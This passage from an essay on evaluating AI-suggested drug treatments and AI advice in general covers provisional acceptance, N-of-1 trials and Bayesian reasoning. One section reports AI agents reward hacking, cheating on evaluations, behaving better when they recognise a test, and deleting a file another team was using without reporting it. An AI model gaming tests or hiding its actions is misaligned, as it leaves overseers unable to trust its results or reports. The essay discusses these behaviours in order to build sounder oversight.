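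How strong this argument is depends on the chance that the drug works, how much harm it does and how quickly a bad decision can be reversed. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of working, and a trial would take three years to find out. If it works, it prevents 20 deaths for every 100 patients treated. If it does not, its side effects cause five. For 100 patients who take it during those three years, the expected result is:

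0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 deaths prevented

Early access is worthwhile in this example, but if the chance of success were only 10%, it would cause 2.5 more deaths than it prevented. The figures are invented, and a drug with milder side effects would be worth offering early at a lower chance of success.

The calculation also assumes that a useless drug is withdrawn after three years. If it instead stays on sale for twelve, and 100 new patients take it every three years, the expected harm rises from 3.5 deaths to 14. The expected benefit of early access stays at six, because a drug that works would have been available after the trial anyway. With these numbers, early access does more harm than good if withdrawal takes longer than about five years. Patients who want early access therefore have a strong interest in a quick and reliable way to withdraw drugs that don't work.

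### What early acceptance needs in order to work

A treatment accepted early can be confirmed later only if someone records an outcome that could show it has failed. Judged by a seizure diary alone, valeriasen would have looked like a success. Doctors also needed brain scans to detect a danger unrelated to the benefit they were looking for. The record should include harms that the treatment's mechanism does not predict, and a measure of daily life as well as a surrogate outcome.

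Next, before the first patient starts, the doctors set a deadline for confirming the treatment. For a disease with 40 known patients, a fixed date may arrive before there is enough evidence, so the deadline could be two years or the tenth patient, whichever comes first. If the doctors need more data at that point, they would have to justify an extension instead of letting the deadline pass.

A named person or committee must then make the decision. Relyvrio left the market quickly because its maker kept a promise, and patients should not have to depend on that. The decision-maker should not profit from the treatment or be the doctor who first recommended it. Such a decision-maker matters more for drugs that an AI suggests, because most of them are already approved for another disease. If aprepitant failed in CLIFAHDD, the FDA would have no approval for that use to withdraw, and doctors could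 keep prescribing it off-label. A hospital or patient registry would need its own committee to make the decision.

The hardest part is deciding what happens if confirmation never comes. In the US, an accelerated approval continues until somebody ends it, so delay keeps the drug on the market. A conditional authorisation in the European Union instead lapses after one year unless regulators renew it. Even so, ataluren, another Duchenne drug, won conditional authorisation in 2014 and did not lose it until 2025, although its later trials had failed to confirm a benefit. Regulators kept renewing it, and when their scientific advisers recommended against renewal in 2023, appeals and reviews took another 18 months.

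If a hospital provisionally accepts an AI's suggestion and the deadline passes without a good result, it could stop giving the drug to new patients but let existing patients who seem to benefit continue. If the drug can be stopped safely and its effects wear off, doctors would compare it with a placebo in an N-of-1 trial for each of these patients before renewing the prescription.

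## How far these methods carry over to AI advice in general

A hospital that provisionally accepts an AI-suggested drug can stop giving it if patients do not improve. People also ask AI systems for advice about software, money, law and public policy, where some decisions take years to go wrong and cannot be reversed. Writers disagree about whether medicine is a good model for overseeing this wider range of advice.

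### Arguments for and against medicine as a model

Supporters of FDA-style regulation for AI mostly admire what regulation made drug companies do. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies AI policy, thinks the slogan "FDA for AI" is crude, but it credits the FDA with turning a market full of quack remedies into one of tested drugs. Companies researched how their drugs worked because they could not sell them otherwise. The institute suggests thinking about the opacity of AI systems in the same way, since developers might also study how their systems work if they had to do so before selling them.

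*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the safety tests that AI companies publish with the early days of drug trials, when regulators took the absence of side effects in a few patients as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, led regulators to demand larger trials with plans registered in advance. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) adds that many side effects appear only once a drug is widely used. Medicine therefore collects reports of harm after approval and uses them to improve later tests.

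Critics think AI differs too much from drugs to be regulated the same way. Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* points out that a new drug costs about $1.1 billion to develop, so regulators have few companies to watch, while almost anyone can adapt an AI model. People can also copy a released model endlessly, and nobody can recall the copies. Carpenter (2024), who studies drug regulation at Harvard, adds that the product is hard to define and that nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that an approval process would favour large companies and could violate the US constitution's protection of speech. It argues instead for voluntary testing and a rapid response to specific threats.

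These critics mainly argue against a government licence for AI models, but a hospital or a city can test the advice it receives without such a licence. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* describes how drug makers declare a drug safe only for a stated use. An organisation could likewise accept an AI's advice on one kind of question without trusting it on others, which would avoid part of the problem of defining the product.

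### What the medical methods depend on

The methods of rare-disease medicine work best when the outcome appears soon, the action is reversible, and an error in one case does not cause errors in others. They also work best when the treatment has not been shaped to pass its test, the treatment stays the same, and someone is accountable for the result.

How soon the outcome appears depends mostly on the question. A programmer who follows an AI's suggestion can often see within minutes whether the program runs, and can restore the old version if it doesn't. Someone who follows an AI's advice on retirement savings may wait 30 years for the result and cannot start again.

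Reversibility also depends on whether the AI only recommends an action or carries it out. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaviour by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the reports and as irreversible or critical in 3.4%. Nobody verified the reports, and people seldom report tasks that went well, so these percentages don't show how often agents fail. But some of the damage seems to have been permanent, and requiring a person to approve the action first might have prevented it.

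In most drug trials, one patient's poor response does not make the next patient respond poorly, but AI agents that work together can pass on their errors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents cheated.

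Shared errors make a test less informative than its size implies. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 250 cases suggests a true error rate below about 1.2%. If the agents worked in groups of ten, and all the agents in a group always made the same mistakes, the 250 cases would count as only 25, and the limit would be about 11%.

A drug's composition stays the same from year to year, but an AI system may change every few weeks. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) finds the comparison with drugs useful but warns about this difference. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that evidence about a changing system should be a running estimate of its risks instead of a single verdict. That makes sense for a busy hospital service, but not for ultra-rare diseases or one-off decisions, which don't provide the steady supply of outcomes a running estimate needs.

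Holding developers accountable produces evidence only if someone requires them to provide it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had allowed onto the market by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Many of the devices analyze common scans, so a shortage of patients cannot explain most of the missing trials. Lunde blames poor financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and rules that let companies rely on a new device's similarity to an older one.

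### An AI can adapt to its test

An AI system can adapt to the trial that tests it, whereas a drug cannot. Aprepitant, for example, acts on the same receptor whether or not anyone is measuring the result. Drug companies do adapt, by choosing outcomes that flatter the drug or hiding bad results, so they must register their plans in advance.

This can happen because developers train AI models by scoring their attempts at many tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If tricking the scorer earns as many points as doing the task, training makes the trick more likely too. MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026) describes such shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking.

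How often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks varies greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

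The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of a few percentage points cannot explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

Cheating, such as looking up published solutions, can make an AI look much more capable than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined how 22 models passed a set of cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but made some models cheat more.

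These results do not show that medical recommenders cheat. MATRIX only scores drug-disease pairs, so it cannot alter a laboratory result. A general-purpose agent might be able to if it chose a drug, analysed the laboratory data and wrote the report.

Suppose such an agent analyses the cell test from the earlier example, in which 30% of the drugs that pass would help patients, and reports some failures as passes. If it did this to 0.8% of the drugs that should fail, 28% of the drugs that pass would help patients. If it did this to 62.8%, only 7% would, and the test would be almost worthless.

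A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

More realistic tests reduce this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 in traditional safety tests, in simulations of ordinary use and in real use. The model showed signs of recognising a test much more often in the traditional tests than in real use. In the simulations, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real use.

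In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) compares AI systems that behave differently when tested to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. University researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. An organisation that relies on an AI's advice should likewise keep measuring the results in everyday use, however well the AI did in testing.

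AI evaluators also have to check how a model got its score, which a drug trial does not require. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, built a tool to search records of its past tests for cases where models cheated. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

For medical advice, the best protection is an outcome the AI can influence only by being right. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) says researchers should test models used in drug approval against what happens to patients, not just against other models. An AI might learn which explanations reviewers like, but that will not reduce a child's seizures. The family should keep a seizure diary, and someone other than the AI should analyse it.

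### A proof, a treatment and a flood barrier

The table shows which methods remain useful for three kinds of advice.

| Method | Proof that a program can check | Reversible treatment | One-off decision with distant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Only to confirm what the proof is about | Yes | Yes, often the main check |
| N-of-1 trial | Not needed | Yes, if effects are quick and wear off | No |
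| Testing the Recommender on many cases | Not needed | Yes | Only on questions with earlier answers |
| Records and outside comparison groups | Not needed | Yes, with a risk of confounding | Sometimes, with few similar cases |
| Early acceptance, later confirmation | Not needed | Yes | Only if the decision can be split into stages |

If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. The program almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the AI's track record hardly matters. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the AI's proofs is valid, and the program accepts every valid proof and one in a billion invalid ones. A proof that passes is then about 99.999% likely to be valid. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they wanted to prove.

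Few questions have a check this good. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Some of its evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

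Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and developers have since released stronger models. The method is still useful for questions that no program can check. Experts who have answered a question but not published the answer can judge an AI's attempt in detail, and the AI cannot have seen their findings. Medical researchers could test a Recommender on trials whose results have not yet been reported, just as the RCT-DUPLICATE team tested its record studies.

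Doctors have no automatic way to check a reversible treatment, but they can learn from trying it. The same methods can work outside medicine. If an AI suggests new timings for the traffic lights at a junction, the city could run an N-of-1 trial there by switching between the old and new timings in random order, a week at a time, and comparing the delays. After 100 such trials at different junctions, the city would also know roughly how often the AI's suggestions work.

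Suppose an AI recommends a height for a city's flood barrier. The city will build the barrier once and may wait 50 years for a storm that tests it. By then, the version of the AI that gave the advice will no longer be in use. People may also disagree about what counts as success, since a higher barrier costs more and blocks the view. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) similarly argues that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than a clinical endpoint.

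Engineers can review the AI's calculations and test a scale model of the barrier. The city can also ask the AI for forecasts that it can check sooner, such as next winter's highest tides. But these forecasts are surrogate endpoints and can mislead as badly as the count of extra heartbeats did in heart medicine. An AI could predict ordinary tides well and still be wrong about a storm worse than any on record. Testing the AI on past decisions is not much more reliable, because its training data may include the outcomes.

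The city may do better to make its decision less final. It could build foundations strong enough for a higher wall and decide on the extra height later. A government with a new policy could start in a few districts chosen at random and compare them with the rest. Working in stages helps only if problems appear before the last stage. A trial in a few districts will not reveal a harm that occurs only when the whole country adopts the policy.

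### Combining evidence without counting it twice

Doctors usually have several pieces of evidence about an AI's suggestion. Bayes' rule shows how to combine them:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the drug works / chance of the evidence if it does not)

Suppose 10% of a Recommender's drug suggestions work, so the odds that a new one works are 1 to 9. A patient completes an N-of-1 trial whose result is six times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

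The AI has also explained how the drug should act on the disease. Her doctors find the explanation convincing and treat it as evidence that is twice as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The odds that the drug works would then be 12 to 9, a probability of 57%.

Counting the mechanism as further evidence would be a mistake. The AI suggested the drug because of this mechanism, and its useless suggestions come with mechanisms too. The 10% success rate already reflects any evidence such explanations provide. If the AI's good and bad suggestions come with equally convincing explanations, the right factor for the explanation is one, and the probability stays at 40%.

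New evidence about the mechanism could raise the probability that a suggestion is correct. Suppose a laboratory tests a step in the AI's explanation using data the AI did not have. If the test succeeds for 80% of the AI's good suggestions and 40% of its useless ones, a success doubles the odds that a suggestion is correct, raising the probability from 40% to 57%. This assumes that the laboratory result and the N-of-1 trial result are linked only by whether the suggestion is good. That assumption would fail if the same person judged both and hoped for good news.

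Whether 40% is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. If a right decision brings a gain G and a wrong one a loss L, acting is better than doing nothing when:

probability of being right > L / (G + L)

Suppose the gain is 10 units. If the patient can stop the drug after a few weeks, a wrong decision might do 5 units of harm, and the threshold is 33%. If the treatment is permanent and a wrong decision does 50 units of harm, the threshold is 83%. A 40% probability of benefit would therefore justify the first treatment but not the second.

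### When urgency becomes an excuse

Accepting a drug at 40% could encourage researchers to settle for weak evidence when they could get better. London and Kimmelman (2020) warned about this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*. Researchers were launching hundreds of studies, and many people thought the emergency justified lower standards. London and Kimmelman replied that a crisis does not make it any easier to tell whether a drug works. In their main example, which *Back to WHAT?* quotes, researchers in North America planned more than 18 trials to give various regimens of one drug, hydroxychloroquine, to over 75,000 patients, competing for recruits and neglecting other ideas.

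The warning applies especially to AI advice, because an AI can suggest drugs far faster than anyone can find patients to test them on. Suppose doctors tried five AI-suggested drugs for CLIFAHDD in separate trials, each with eight patients and no control group. They would use all 40 known patients and might still not know whether any of the drugs worked.

According to Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, London and Kimmelman recommend "master protocols", which test several treatments under one plan. Testing four drugs in four ordinary trials takes eight groups of patients, because each trial has its own placebo group, but only five if the drugs share one. London and Kimmelman also ask doctors to avoid small uncontrolled studies, as well as off-label use of unproven drugs that could interfere with recruitment to trials.

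The usual reply, which also supports early approval, is that waiting for evidence harms people too. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, they want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster instead of accepting slow trials as fixed.

Doctors sometimes have to act before there is any direct evidence. *The resilience of public science and effectiveness of policy handling* notes that the first advice on COVID-19 had to rest on scientific first principles because the disease was new. Research soon provided a better basis for advice. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* argues that uncertainty about a measure strengthens the case for studying it, in response to the claim that a serious enough danger justifies acting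 on little evidence.

The harm of waiting can justify giving a drug early, but not failing to find out what the drug did. Registering a patient before treatment takes minutes, and randomising the order of treatment periods takes little longer, although the trial itself can take months. Ethical review can also be made faster without lowering ethical standards. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* reports that pandemic guidelines kept their standards but allowed more flexible ways of reviewing studies and obtaining consent.

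The conflict is real when a controlled study would delay treatment for someone who may die waiting. London and Kimmelman say that a study must have a credible prospect of recruiting enough patients in time for the results to be useful. Their argument therefore does not require a 186-patient trial in a disease with 40 patients. But it does count against an uncontrolled study when a pooled series of N-of-1 trials is possible.

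Unlike treatments for rare diseases, most AI advice reaches enough people for a large trial. A company whose chatbot advises millions of users about sleep or debt could give a random half of them a different version of the advice and compare the results within months. The Petrie-Flom Center likewise argues that drug regulators should ask for the evidence patients need, and should require a randomised trial if nothing else can settle the question.
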